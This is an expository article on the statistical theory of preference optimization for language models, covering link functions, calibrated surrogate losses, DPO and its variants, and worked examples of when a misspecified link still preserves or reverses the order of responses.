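# When a preference loss recovers the right order of responses under an unknown link function

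## Preference data, link functions and surrogate losses

Preference optimization methods train language models on comparative judgments. An annotator, either a person or a second language model, is given a prompt with two candidate responses and marks the better one. An algorithm then adjusts the language model, or a separate reward model that scores each response, so that its outputs agree as closely as possible with many such judgments. Developers use comparisons largely because comparing responses is easier for annotators than writing exemplary ones.

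Most of these methods minimize a loss that assumes a link function, a formula that turns a difference in quality into a probability of being chosen. Developers usually pick the logistic curve, but nobody observes the annotators' link directly, and real annotators may follow another curve or none at all. Statistical learning theory has long studied what happens when an algorithm minimizes one quantity as a stand-in for another, and its results bear on whether a model fitted with the wrong link still ranks the better response first.

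### Comparisons and the preference probability

Annotators disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves, so the outcome of a comparison is random. For a prompt x and two responses y and y', the preference probability η(x, y, y') is the probability that an annotator chooses y over y'. If 70 of every 100 annotators would choose y, then η(x, y, y') = 0.7. If the order of presentation has no effect, then η(x, y', y) = 1 − η(x, y, y').

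The comparison distribution determines which pairs annotators see and how often. In the usual pipeline, both responses come from the language model before preference training, and comparisons are sparse. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. A typical preference dataset has N/2 comparisons for N responses, so each response is compared only once. A reward model must therefore generalize from features of the text, and how it orders any one pair depends on what it learned from others.

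### Link functions

Suppose that each response has a quality r(x, y), a single number, and that preferences depend only on the difference in quality:

η(x, y, y') = F(r(x, y) − r(x, y')).

The function F is the link. It is increasing, because a response with a larger advantage should win more often, and it satisfies F(t) = 1 − F(−t), because swapping the responses swaps their probabilities of winning. Hence F(0) = 1/2. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic function, F(t) = σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Thurstone's 1927 model uses the probit link, where F is the standard normal distribution function Φ.

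| Difference in quality | Logistic link | Probit link |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.691 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.841 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.977 |

Both links give the higher-quality response a win probability above 1/2 in every row, so they agree on the order. Their probabilities differ, though. At a gap of 1, the better response wins 73.1% of comparisons under the logistic link and 84.1% under the probit. Part of this difference comes from the units in which quality is measured. Multiplying the gap by about 1.67 before applying the logistic link also gives 0.841 at a gap of 1. But at a gap of 2, the rescaled logistic link gives 0.966 and the probit gives 0.977, and no choice of unit makes the two agree everywhere.

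Sun and colleagues derive both links by assuming that each annotator adds a personal bias to the true quality of each response and picks the response with the higher total. F is then the distribution function of the difference between two biases. The link is logistic if the biases are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with a common scale, and probit if they are normally distributed. So the link describes how annotators err and disagree, which a developer rarely knows. Sun and colleagues attribute the logistic link's popularity to its empirical fit in rating players and its mathematical convenience.

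### From comparisons to a reward model or a policy

A reward model assigns a score s(x, y) to each response. When an annotator has chosen y over y', the standard training loss for that comparison is

−log σ(s(x, y) − s(x, y')).

With a score difference of 1 in favour of y, the loss is 0.313 if the annotator chose y and 1.313 if the annotator chose y'. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the choice under Bradley–Terry, and minimizing its average is logistic regression on score differences (see the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). It depends only on score differences within a prompt, so adding a constant to all scores for the same prompt doesn't change it. A score-difference model is any model that compares two responses by subtracting one response's score from the other's.

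The next stage trains the language model itself. Regarded as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses, the language model is a policy. Training seeks the policy with the highest average score minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy π_ref. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another, and the reference policy is normally the model before preference training. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The problem has an exact solution:

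π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(s(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing Z(x) means summing over every possible response, so developers have usually approached the solution by reinforcement learning.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round this. Solving the equation above for the score gives

s(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

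The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss on the policy alone. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) minimizes the average over the data of

−log σ(β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − β log(π(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x))),

where y is again the chosen response. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step carries a weight, σ(s(x, y') − s(x, y)), which is close to 1 when the current scores have the pair badly reversed and close to 0 when they already have it right by a wide gap.

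The exponential in the policy comes from the KL penalty and would be there under any link, but the logistic function in the loss comes from Bradley–Terry, so a wrong link causes errors through the loss. Rafailov and colleagues also show that, under mild assumptions, every scoring function corresponds to some policy, up to a constant for each prompt. With an unrestricted policy class, DPO and reward modelling therefore solve the same fitting problem, and results about one apply to the other.

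### Misranking risk and its surrogates

Let f(x, y, y') be any predicted difference between two responses, positive when the prediction favours y. The misranking risk of f is the probability that its sign disagrees with the observed preference, for a pair drawn from the comparison distribution and an annotator drawn at random. A prediction of zero counts as half an error. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, treat ranking this way and observe that it is binary classification with a pair as the input.

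The best possible predictor matches the majority preference on every pair, so its sign is the sign of η − 1/2. It still errs whenever an annotator disagrees with the majority. On a pair with η = 0.7, it errs 30% of the time, and a predictor with the opposite sign errs 70% of the time. The wrong sign raises the error rate by 40 percentage points, or |2η − 1| in general. On a pair with η = 0.51, the increase is only 2 points. The excess misranking risk, meaning the risk minus the lowest risk any predictor could reach, is the average of this increase over pairs drawn from the comparison distribution, with pairs that have the right sign counted as zero. A predictor can therefore reverse many near-ties and still have a small excess risk.

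For DPO, the predicted difference is a difference of log-ratios. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, call one minus its misranking risk the contextual preference accuracy. This measures how often the probability of the preferred response, relative to that of the other response, is higher under the policy than under the reference policy. The policy may still give the preferred response the lower probability.

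Misranking risk is hard to minimize directly. A small change in a network's parameters usually leaves every sign unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the optimizer no direction to follow. The problem is also non-convex, and for some classes of predictors it is NP-hard (Rigollet, 2015, *Mathematics of Machine Learning*). Developers can instead minimize a surrogate loss, an easier function that replaces the count of errors. Examples are the logistic loss, the exponential loss and the hinge loss, which falls in a straight line to zero and then stays there. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) relates the risk under such a loss to the risk of error. A surrogate is calibrated if driving its excess risk to zero over all predictors also drives the excess misranking risk to zero.

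The logistic loss thus has two separate justifications. It is the correct likelihood only if annotators follow the logistic link, but as a surrogate it only has to lead to the right signs, which it might do even under very different links.

### How much can be unknown about the link

In the mildest case of an unknown link function, η = F(r(x, y) − r(x, y')) holds for all pairs, but the increasing function F is unspecified. Kallus (2025) trains policies under this assumption in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*. Sun and colleagues assume nearly the same thing, that an annotator's chance of picking the better response is some increasing function of the gap in quality, with values between 1/2 and 1.

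A shared link function F implies a property that preference data can contradict. If A, B and C are responses to one prompt and r(A) > r(B), then r(A) − r(C) > r(B) − r(C). Since F is increasing, η(A, C) ≥ η(B, C), so the better response beats any third response at least as often as the worse one does. This property is called strong stochastic transitivity, and it holds whatever the shape of F. Similarly, if r(B) > r(C), then η(A, C) ≥ η(A, B). For example, if A beats B in 70% of comparisons and B beats C in 80%, then A must beat C in at least 80%.

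The converse fails, because preferences can be strongly transitive without any common link. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, give an example with four cars, ordered 1 to 4 in both comfort and fuel economy. A buyer always takes the more economical car if the difference in economy is large and otherwise leans towards comfort. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8, car 1 beats car 3 with probability 7/8, and car 2 always beats car 4. Under a common link, the first two probabilities would make the gap between cars 1 and 2 larger than that between cars 3 and 4. Adding the gap between cars 2 and 3 to both would make the gap between cars 1 and 3 larger than that between cars 2 and 4, yet car 2 beats car 4 more often than car 1 beats car 3.

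Such cases may be common, because people weigh several attributes at once. Shah and colleagues cite experiments dating back to the 1950s in which models with a fixed link fitted human choices poorly, while strong transitivity usually held. These experiments give reason to doubt the logistic link, but they did not involve language-model responses, so they don't show how far off it is for preference data.

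The unknown link may also vary from pair to pair. Annotators may compare two short factual answers reliably but struggle to compare an essay with a bulleted list, even if the gap in quality is the same. Each pair has its own increasing link, and the links share only the value 1/2 at zero difference. Kallus traces this model to Manski's work in econometrics from 1975 on. Equivalently, annotator error may have a different spread and shape for each pair, provided its median stays at zero. The better response still wins a majority of comparisons, but strong transitivity can fail. For example, A may beat B in 90% of comparisons and B may beat C in 90%, while A beats C in only 60%.

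Weak stochastic transitivity still holds, meaning that the responses can be ordered so that each beats every lower one at least half the time. But probabilities are considerably harder to estimate under this weaker assumption. Shah and colleagues prove that, with n items and one comparison per pair, strong transitivity lets the mean squared error shrink as 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. Under weak transitivity, the worst-case error of any estimator is almost as bad as with no assumption at all.

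In the most general case, there is no scalar quality. The probabilities η can take any values, as long as swapping two responses turns η into 1 − η. A may beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each in 60% of comparisons, and then no ranking agrees with all three majorities. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) develops statistical models for such data. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) describes how the assumptions nest. Bradley–Terry and probit preferences are special cases of a common link, which implies strong transitivity, which implies weak transitivity.

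### Sign, order and policy

Whether a loss works under an unknown link depends on what it is supposed to recover. The least demanding target is the right sign for each pair that the comparison distribution produces, meaning that f(x, y, y') is positive where η exceeds 1/2 and negative where η is below 1/2. A predictor meets this target exactly when its excess misranking risk is zero. The target makes sense even for cyclic preferences, because the signs need not be consistent with a ranking.

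A score s puts all responses in the right order if s(x, y) > s(x, y') whenever r(x, y) > r(x, y'), including for pairs that no annotator saw. Equivalently, s is a strictly increasing transformation of r. Sun and colleagues call this order consistency, extend it to responses to different prompts, and argue that it suffices for uses such as sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest score. A score-difference model with the right sign on every possible pair also has the right order. The two targets differ when annotators compare only some pairs, or when the single set of scores that minimizes the loss gets the sign of one pair wrong but fits others better.

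The right policy is the solution to the KL-regularized problem with the true quality r in place of the learned score. It depends on the sizes of the quality gaps as well as their signs. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference policy and β = 1. If their qualities are 0, 1 and 2, the best response gets a probability of 67%. If they are 0, 1 and 4, the order is the same but the probability rises to 94%. If the developer fixes how far the policy may move from the reference instead of fixing β, multiplying all qualities by a positive constant no longer changes the right policy, but changing the relative sizes of the gaps still does. Kallus therefore distinguishes matching the signs of the true quality differences, which he considers valuable in itself, from finding the policy that the true quality would select.

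## Why a wrong link still gives the right sign for a single pair

A broad class of losses recovers the right sign on each pair, whatever link the annotators follow. This follows from analyzing each pair separately, under the assumption that the predictor can take any value on one pair regardless of its values on the others.

### One pair as a classification problem

Fix a prompt and two responses, y and y', and let u be the predicted difference between them. A margin loss is a function φ that costs φ(u) when the annotator chooses y and φ(−u) when the annotator chooses y'. For the logistic loss, φ(u) = log(1 + e^(−u)), which is the same as −log σ(u). The average cost of predicting u is the conditional risk

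C(u) = ηφ(u) + (1 − η)φ(−u).

An unrestricted predictor can have a different u for every pair, so minimizing the average loss over all pairs means minimizing C on each pair separately.

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer y, so η = 0.7. For the logistic loss, the slope of C is σ(u) − 0.7, which is zero at u = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847. For the squared loss (1 − u)², C(u) = 1 − 0.8u + u², which is smallest at u = 0.4. For the hinge loss max(0, 1 − u), C(u) equals 1 − 0.4u between −1 and 1 and rises after that, so its minimum is at u = 1. The same calculation gives the following best predictions for other majorities.

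| Loss | Best u | η = 0.55 | η = 0.7 | η = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(η/(1 − η)) | 0.201 | 0.847 | 2.944 |
| Exponential, e^(−u) | ½ log(η/(1 − η)) | 0.100 | 0.424 | 1.472 |
| Squared | 2η − 1 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.900 |
| Hinge | sign of η − ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every entry is positive, so all four losses rank the response that the majority prefers higher, and the entries differ only in size. The logistic prediction grows without limit as the majority approaches unanimity, while the hinge prediction is the same for a 55% majority as for a 95% one.

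### Which losses give the right sign

A surrogate loss is Fisher consistent for this problem if every predictor that minimizes its risk also minimizes the misranking risk. The logistic loss has this property because its risk is minimized by the log-odds log(η/(1 − η)), which are positive exactly when η exceeds 1/2. But training rarely reaches an exact minimum, so developers need calibration, which also covers predictors whose risk is close to minimal.

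Bartlett and colleagues reduce calibration to a condition on a single pair. For every η other than 1/2, the lowest conditional risk attainable when u is zero or has the wrong sign must be strictly higher than the lowest attainable with any u. Without this gap, a sequence of predictors could approach the minimum risk while keeping the wrong sign. They then prove that a convex margin loss is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero with φ'(0) < 0.

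To see that the condition suffices, take η > 1/2. The slope of C at zero is

ηφ'(0) − (1 − η)φ'(0) = (2η − 1)φ'(0),

which is negative, so some small positive u has a lower risk than u = 0. Since C is convex, it never falls below its tangent at zero, and to the left of zero this tangent is higher than φ(0). Hence every negative prediction has a risk of at least φ(0), while some positive predictions have less. The case η < 1/2 is the mirror image.

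The condition is also necessary. If φ'(0) is zero or positive and η > 1/2, convexity keeps C at or above φ(0) to the right of zero, so no positive prediction gives a lower value of C than predicting a tie. If φ instead has a kink at zero, with slope a on the left and a larger slope b on the right, the slope of C just to the right of zero is ηb − (1 − η)a. This equals (b − a)/2 at η = 1/2, which is positive, and it stays positive for η slightly above 1/2. For those values of η, again, no positive prediction gives a lower value of C than predicting a tie.

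Bartlett and colleagues give a loss with a kink at zero, e^(−2u) for u ≤ 0 and e^(−u) for u > 0. It is strictly convex and decreasing everywhere, yet the prediction that minimizes its expected value is zero on any pair whose majority is smaller than two-thirds. A hinge loss with its corner moved to zero, max(0, −u), is worse, because u = 0 is optimal on every pair. The usual hinge loss passes the test because its corner is at 1.

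A loss that fails the test may still work for some data. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds* (2025) defines consistency for one data distribution at a time, so the kinked loss would be consistent under its definition for data in which every majority exceeds two-thirds. Calibration covers all distributions. A developer who doesn't know the link needs this stronger property, because the link helps determine how large the majorities are.

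The proof does not use the annotators' link F, because the loss depends on annotators only through η. The result therefore holds under a logistic or probit link, under a separate link for each pair, and when there is no scalar quality. For the cycle of 60% majorities among A, B and C, the prediction that minimises the logistic loss is 0.405 in favour of the winner on each pair.

### The link that a loss implies

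At the best prediction the slope of C is zero, so ηφ'(u) = (1 − η)φ'(−u). Solving for η gives

G(u) = φ'(−u) / (φ'(−u) + φ'(u)).

The function G is called the loss's implied link because it turns the best prediction back into a preference probability. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) shows that a differentiable margin loss has only one such function, unless the loss has flat stretches, and that converting predictions to probabilities with any other function gives inconsistent estimates. The implied link is σ(u) for the logistic loss, σ(2u) for the exponential loss, and the straight line (1 + u)/2, for u between −1 and 1, for the squared loss. A developer who trained with the squared loss and passed its prediction of 0.4 through the logistic curve would get a probability of 0.60 instead of 0.70.

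Now suppose that annotators follow a link F and that the true gap in quality is t. Then η = F(t), and the best prediction satisfies G(u) = F(t), so

u = G⁻¹(F(t)).

When the implied link is the true one, u equals t. A wrong link makes u differ from t in size, but u is still positive exactly when t is, because F and G are both increasing and equal 1/2 at zero. If annotators have a probit link and the developer uses the logistic loss, the distortion is as follows.

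| True gap t | Preference probability | Best logistic prediction u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.807 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 1.668 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 3.760 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 6.606 |

Doubling the gap from 1 to 2 multiplies the prediction by 2.25, so a change of units can't undo the distortion. The predicted probabilities are still exact. For a gap of 1, σ(1.668) is 0.841, the share of annotators who prefer the better response. With an unrestricted predictor, the logistic loss therefore recovers η under any link, and the error arises only when someone interprets u as a gap in quality. If each pair has its own link, the signs are still right, but a larger u may no longer mean a larger gap.

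The hinge loss has no invertible link, since its best prediction is 1 for every η strictly between 1/2 and 1. Reid and Williamson explain the difference by generalizing calibration to other thresholds. A loss is calibrated at a threshold c if minimizing it shows whether η is above or below c. Ranking a pair requires calibration only at c = 1/2. They prove that a loss on predicted probabilities is calibrated at every threshold between 0 and 1 exactly when it is strictly proper, meaning the true probability is its unique minimizer. The logistic loss is strictly proper once its predictions pass through σ. The hinge loss is calibrated at 1/2, so minimizing it shows which response the majority prefers, but not whether that majority is larger than, say, 80%.

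### From excess loss to excess misranking

Calibration by itself doesn't determine how fast the misranking risk falls as the surrogate risk approaches its minimum. For a convex calibrated loss, a prediction with the wrong sign has a conditional risk of at least φ(0), so it exceeds the minimum by at least φ(0) − min C. Bartlett and colleagues express this smallest penalty as a function ψ(θ), where θ = |2η − 1| is also the amount that the wrong sign adds to the error rate on the pair. Because ψ is convex, averaging over pairs gives

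ψ(excess misranking risk) ≤ excess surrogate risk

for every predictor and every distribution of pairs and preferences. They calculate ψ for the hinge, squared and exponential losses. For the logistic loss, min C is the entropy of a coin toss with probability η, and ψ follows from the same formula.

| Loss | ψ(θ) | Smallest penalty at η = 0.7 | Largest excess misranking risk when excess loss is 0.01 |
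|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Squared | θ² | 0.160 | 0.100 |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.083 | 0.141 |
| Logistic | ½[(1 + θ)log(1 + θ) + (1 − θ)log(1 − θ)] | 0.082 | 0.141 |

Bartlett and colleagues also prove that no better bound of this form holds for all distributions. The last column depends partly on how each loss is scaled. Dividing the logistic loss by log 2, so that it equals 1 at u = 0 like the other three, would lower its entry to 0.118.

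The hinge loss has the most favourable transfer function, but slower convergence may offset this advantage when data are finite. In Bartlett and colleagues' analysis, flatter losses have better transfer functions, but the excess surrogate risk can shrink faster with more curved losses. With n observations and a small enough convex class of predictors, it can shrink at a rate close to 1/n for a curved loss, compared with 1/√n for a very flat one.

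Wills and colleagues give a simpler bound for the logistic loss, which they present as a standard result applied to DPO. They state it in terms of contextual preference accuracy, or one minus the misranking risk. Write q = σ(u) for the predicted probability that y wins. The conditional risk is −η log q − (1 − η) log(1 − q), and its minimum is at q = η. Subtracting the minimum leaves

η log(η/q) + (1 − η) log((1 − η)/(1 − q)),

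which is the KL divergence between a coin toss with probability η and one with probability q. Pinsker's inequality states that |η − q| is at most the square root of half this divergence. When the prediction has the wrong sign, q and η are on opposite sides of 1/2, so η is at least as far from q as it is from 1/2. The added error on the pair therefore satisfies

|2η − 1| ≤ 2|η − q| ≤ √(2 · KL).

Since the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, taking the average over pairs gives

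excess misranking risk ≤ √2 · √(excess logistic risk).

If the excess logistic risk is 0.01, the bound is 0.141, so the predictor may disagree with annotators up to 14.1 percentage points more often than the best predictor does. To guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point, the excess logistic risk would have to be at most 0.00005.

In the worst case, every pair has a majority of about 57% and the predictor slightly favours the wrong response on all of them, so it errs on 57% of comparisons instead of 43%. If every majority were 90%, each wrong sign would add at least 0.368 to that pair's expected logistic loss. With an average excess of 0.01, at most 2.7% of pairs could then have the wrong sign, which would add about 2.2 percentage points to the misranking risk. Bartlett and colleagues use a noise exponent α, between 0 and 1, that is larger when near-ties are rarer. For the squared,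 exponential and logistic losses, the excess misranking risk is at most a constant times the excess surrogate risk raised to the power 1/(2 − α). The bound is a square root at α = 0 and linear at α = 1. Pairs of responses from the same language model are probably often close in quality, so developers can't count on the faster rate.

The excess risk is also hard to observe. If every majority is 70%, even a perfect predictor has a logistic loss of 0.611, so a loss of 0.621 on new comparisons means an excess of 0.01. A developer with one judgment per pair can measure the 0.621 but cannot directly measure the 0.611.

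### DPO, IPO and SLiC as one family

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that DPO and many of its alternatives, though derived separately, differ only in the choice of margin loss. Each method minimizes the average of f(βρ) for some function f, where ρ is the difference of log-ratios in the DPO loss, without the factor β. DPO uses the logistic loss, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) the squared loss (βρ − 1)², and Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) the hinge loss max(0, 1 − βρ). The original SLiC also has a supervised term, which Tang and colleagues leave out. All three losses have negative slopes at βρ = 0 (−1/2, −2 and −1), so all three methods pass the test for calibration.

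With β = 1 and η = 0.7, the best unrestricted predictions, which here equal ρ, are again 0.847 for DPO, 0.4 for IPO and 1 for SLiC. Training therefore multiplies the odds of the preferred response against the other one by 2.33, 1.49 and 2.72 respectively, so all three shift probability in the right direction. For near-ties, DPO and IPO differ mostly by a constant factor. At η = 0.55 the logistic prediction is almost exactly twice the squared one, so doubling β in DPO gives nearly the same ρ as in IPO. The ratio rises to 3.3 at η = 0.95 and is infinite when annotators are unanimous, because IPO stops at βρ = 1 while DPO pushes ρ upwards without limit for any β.

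Tang and colleagues compared six losses on a summarization task, using models with at most 700 million parameters. With a larger preference model as the judge, all six reached a similar peak win rate at a similar KL divergence from the initial policy. The best β was about 1 for the squared loss and its truncated version, and about 10 for most of the others. In a second experiment, a language model compared summaries from policies trained with different losses at β = 0.1, and every head-to-head win rate was between 46% and 53%. We would expect these results if the losses agree on signs and β absorbs much of the difference in size. But they are weak evidence for the theory, because the experiments covered only one task and measured the quality of generated summaries instead of misranking.

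One of the six is the Savage loss, 1/(1 + e^u)². Tang and colleagues list it among convex losses, but it levels off for large negative u and isn't convex, so the test on φ'(0) doesn't settle whether it is calibrated, but a direct calculation does. With q = σ(u), its conditional risk is (q − η)² + η(1 − η), which is smallest at q = η. The Savage loss therefore has the same best predictions and the same implied link as the logistic loss, despite its different shape. In Reid and Williamson's terms, both combine the logistic link with a proper loss, which is the logarithmic loss for the logistic loss and the squared error of the predicted probability for the Savage loss.

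In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build a general account of DPO on proper losses. They point out that three parts of DPO derive from the logarithmic loss: the logistic function is its standard link, the logistic loss is its convex counterpart for real-valued predictions, and the KL divergence measures the excess of the logarithmic loss over its minimum. Other proper losses lead to other penalties on the distance from the reference policy, and the prompt-level constant still cancels. To model human choice, they replace Bradley–Terry with axioms that imply a scalar quality and a common, strictly increasing link F. Their main claim is that any reward and loss functions their framework allows are compatible with any of these models of choice, even when the loss isn't convex.

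This account widens the range of losses that a theory of choice can justify, and it weakens the argument that DPO depends on Bradley–Terry. It doesn't bound the misranking risk, and its axioms leave out cyclic preferences. It allows annotators to abstain, so F(t) + F(−t) can be less than 1. If the developer discards abstentions, the remaining annotators choose y with probability F(t)/(F(t) + F(−t)). This probability is above 1/2 exactly when t is positive, so a calibrated loss still gives the right sign.

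### Any value on any pair

Bartlett and colleagues distinguish three sources of error: finite data, a limited class of predictors, and a surrogate loss. In their theorem, they isolate the third by assuming unlimited data and a predictor that can be any function of the pair.

With finite data, the sign can be wrong even for a single pair. If only one annotator has judged the pair, the observed frequency of choosing y is 0 or 1. Minimizing the logistic loss with an unrestricted predictor then drives u towards plus or minus infinity, with the sign matching that annotator's choice. When η = 0.7, that sign is wrong 30% of the time. Reward models must also generalize from sparse comparisons, so they can't take arbitrary values on every pair.

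A reward model or a DPO policy compares responses by subtracting scores, so it is restricted in this way even with unlimited data. The bounds above still apply, but they measure the model's excess risk relative to the best unrestricted predictor, and the model may be unable to reduce that excess to zero. Tang and colleagues therefore state their consistency result for general functions of two responses, and only conjecture that some of its consequences carry over to models with one score per response.

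If three responses have qualities 0, 1 and 2 and annotators follow a probit link, fitting the logistic loss to each pair separately gives a score difference of 1.668 for each neighbouring pair and 3.760 for the outer pair. No single set of scores can give all three differences, because the two neighbouring differences must add up to the outer one, and 1.668 + 1.668 is 3.336.

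## One score per response: when a wrong link keeps or reverses the order

A single set of scores can't match all three of these differences exactly. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the average logistic loss is lowest when neighbouring scores are 1.728 apart and the outer scores are 3.456 apart. The model then predicts that the better response wins 84.9% of neighbouring comparisons instead of 84.1%, and 96.9% of outer ones instead of 97.7%. All three differences still have the right sign. But because the pairs share scores, improving the fit on one pair can worsen it on another, so the argument for a single pair no longer rules out a wrong sign.

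Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no scores fit the preferences, minimizing the logistic loss gives the closest Bradley–Terry model. Since the excess loss on each pair is a KL divergence, this is the model with the smallest average divergence from the true preferences, and frequent pairs count for more. They tested this by altering synthetic Bradley–Terry preferences so that no scores fitted them but the closest Bradley–Terry model stayed the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the error of the learned scores relative to that model fell from 0.253 to 0.073. The predicted probabilities were still off by 0.066 on average, against 0.028 for the unaltered preferences. The result doesn't guarantee that the closest model has the right order, which depends largely on which pairs annotators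 see.

### When both responses come from one distribution

Suppose that, for a given prompt, the two responses in every pair are drawn independently from the same distribution q over finitely many responses. Sampling twice from the same language model with the same settings satisfies this, and Wills and colleagues assume it in their analysis of DPO. Suppose also that every preference probability is strictly between 0 and 1 and that each response can have any score. Let the loss φ be nonnegative, strictly convex and differentiable, with φ'(u) + φ'(−u) < 0 for every u. The logistic, squared and exponential losses all meet these conditions, and their sums are −1, −4 and −(e^u + e^(−u)), respectively.

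Write η_ij for the probability that response i beats response j, with η_ii = 1/2. The average loss is

Σ_i Σ_j q_i q_j [η_ij φ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − η_ij) φ(s_j − s_i)].

It has a minimum because a very large score difference is costly whenever some annotators disagree with it. Setting the derivative with respect to s_i to zero and dividing by 2q_i shows that t = s_i solves

Σ_j q_j [η_ij φ'(t − s_j) − (1 − η_ij) φ'(s_j − t)] = 0.

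The left side, which we call H_i(t), rises with t because φ' is increasing. It falls when any η_ij rises, because its derivative with respect to η_ij is q_j[φ'(t − s_j) + φ'(s_j − t)], which is negative. The weights q_j and the scores s_j are the same in every response's equation, so the equations for two responses differ only in their preference probabilities.

Suppose i is better than k under some common link. Strong stochastic transitivity gives η_ij ≥ η_kj for every j, with strict inequality when j is i or k. Hence H_i(t) < H_k(t) for every t. Since H_k(s_k) = 0, H_i(s_k) is negative. H_i is increasing, so it reaches zero at some s_i > s_k.

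The argument relies on the link only for strong stochastic transitivity. So when draws are independent and scores are unrestricted, any loss that meets the conditions recovers the right order under any common link, even if the developer doesn't know which one the annotators follow.

The conditions on the loss matter. The hinge loss, which is neither strictly convex nor differentiable, can leave ties. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 60% of comparisons, and all three pairs are equally common. The average hinge loss is lowest whenever A's score is 1 above C's and B's score is anywhere from C's to A's, so B can tie with A.

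### The order of average win rates

For the logistic loss, the equation for s_i simplifies to

Σ_j q_j σ(s_i − s_j) = Σ_j q_j η_ij.

The right side is the average win rate of response i against a random draw from q. The left side is the same increasing function of s_i for every response, so the scores rank the responses by average win rate. Voting theorists call this order the Borda count. The squared loss gives the same order, with s_i equal to twice the average win rate up to a constant. Under the exponential loss, a win counts for more against a response with a high score and a defeat counts for more against one with a low score, so average win rates alone don't determine the order, although strong transitivity does.

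Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the Borda result for the logistic loss when annotators see all pairs equally often. They credit a similar earlier result to Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014), in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, a paper on when ranking algorithms converge to an optimal ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a direct counterpart of the result on unknown links. If annotators' deviations from a response's mean utility are independent and have the same distribution for every response, then, under a mild condition on that distribution, the logistic loss orders responses by mean utility. This covers a logistic loss fitted to probit annotators, whose deviations are normal. The derivation above extends this result to other losses and to pairs seen unequally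 often.

Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty on squared scores so that the loss has a minimum even when annotators are unanimous. The penalty doesn't change the order when all responses are equally frequent, but it can when frequencies differ, because the same penalty shrinks the scores of rare responses more than those of common ones. A good response that the model rarely produces could then score below a slightly worse one that it produces often.

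The Borda order can also contradict the majorities when pairs don't share a common link. Suppose that A beats B in 55% of comparisons, A beats C in 55%, and B beats C in 95%. A wins a majority against both others, but if the three responses are equally common, B wins 70% of its comparisons with the other two and A wins only 55%, so the logistic loss scores B above A by 0.44. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist. These preferences are weakly but not strongly transitive, so they fit the model in which each pair has its own link, and independent sampling doesn't guarantee the right order under that model. The order also depends on q. In this example, A ranks first if C makes up less than one-ninth of the responses.

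A further problem arises when annotators want different things. In a synthetic experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues number the alternatives from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone gives alternative a the utility a. From 0.8 upwards, half of the annotators give it 2a and half give it 0, so its mean utility is still a. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count (the average win rate) instead of the mean. A short calculation gives alternative 1, which has the highest mean utility, an average win rate of only 55%, compared with about 90% for alternatives just below 0.8. A different loss wouldn't fix this, because annotators split evenly between alternatives 0.79 and 1, and the comparisons don't show how strongly each half feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can recover the order of mean utilities from comparisons in every such case.

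### Four responses and three comparisons

Without independent sampling, the order can be wrong even under a common link. In one example, four responses have true qualities A = 0.1, B = 0, C = −0.9 and D = −1.9. Annotators follow a probit link and compare only A with C, C with D, and D with B. These pairs form a chain without loops, so for any three differences, some set of scores matches them exactly.

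| Pair | True gap | Preference probability | Logistic score difference | Squared-loss score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 1.0 | 0.841 | 1.668 | 0.683 |
| C over D | 1.0 | 0.841 | 1.668 | 0.683 |
| B over D | 1.9 | 0.971 | 3.521 | 0.943 |
| A over B (never compared) | 0.1 | 0.540 | −0.185 | 0.423 |

The last row follows from the other three. For the logistic loss,

s_A − s_B = 1.668 + 1.668 − 3.521 = −0.185,

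so B ranks above A, although A would win 54% of direct comparisons. The logistic loss is as low as any predictor could make it, and every pair that annotators compared has the right sign. No test on further comparisons from the same distribution would reveal the error.

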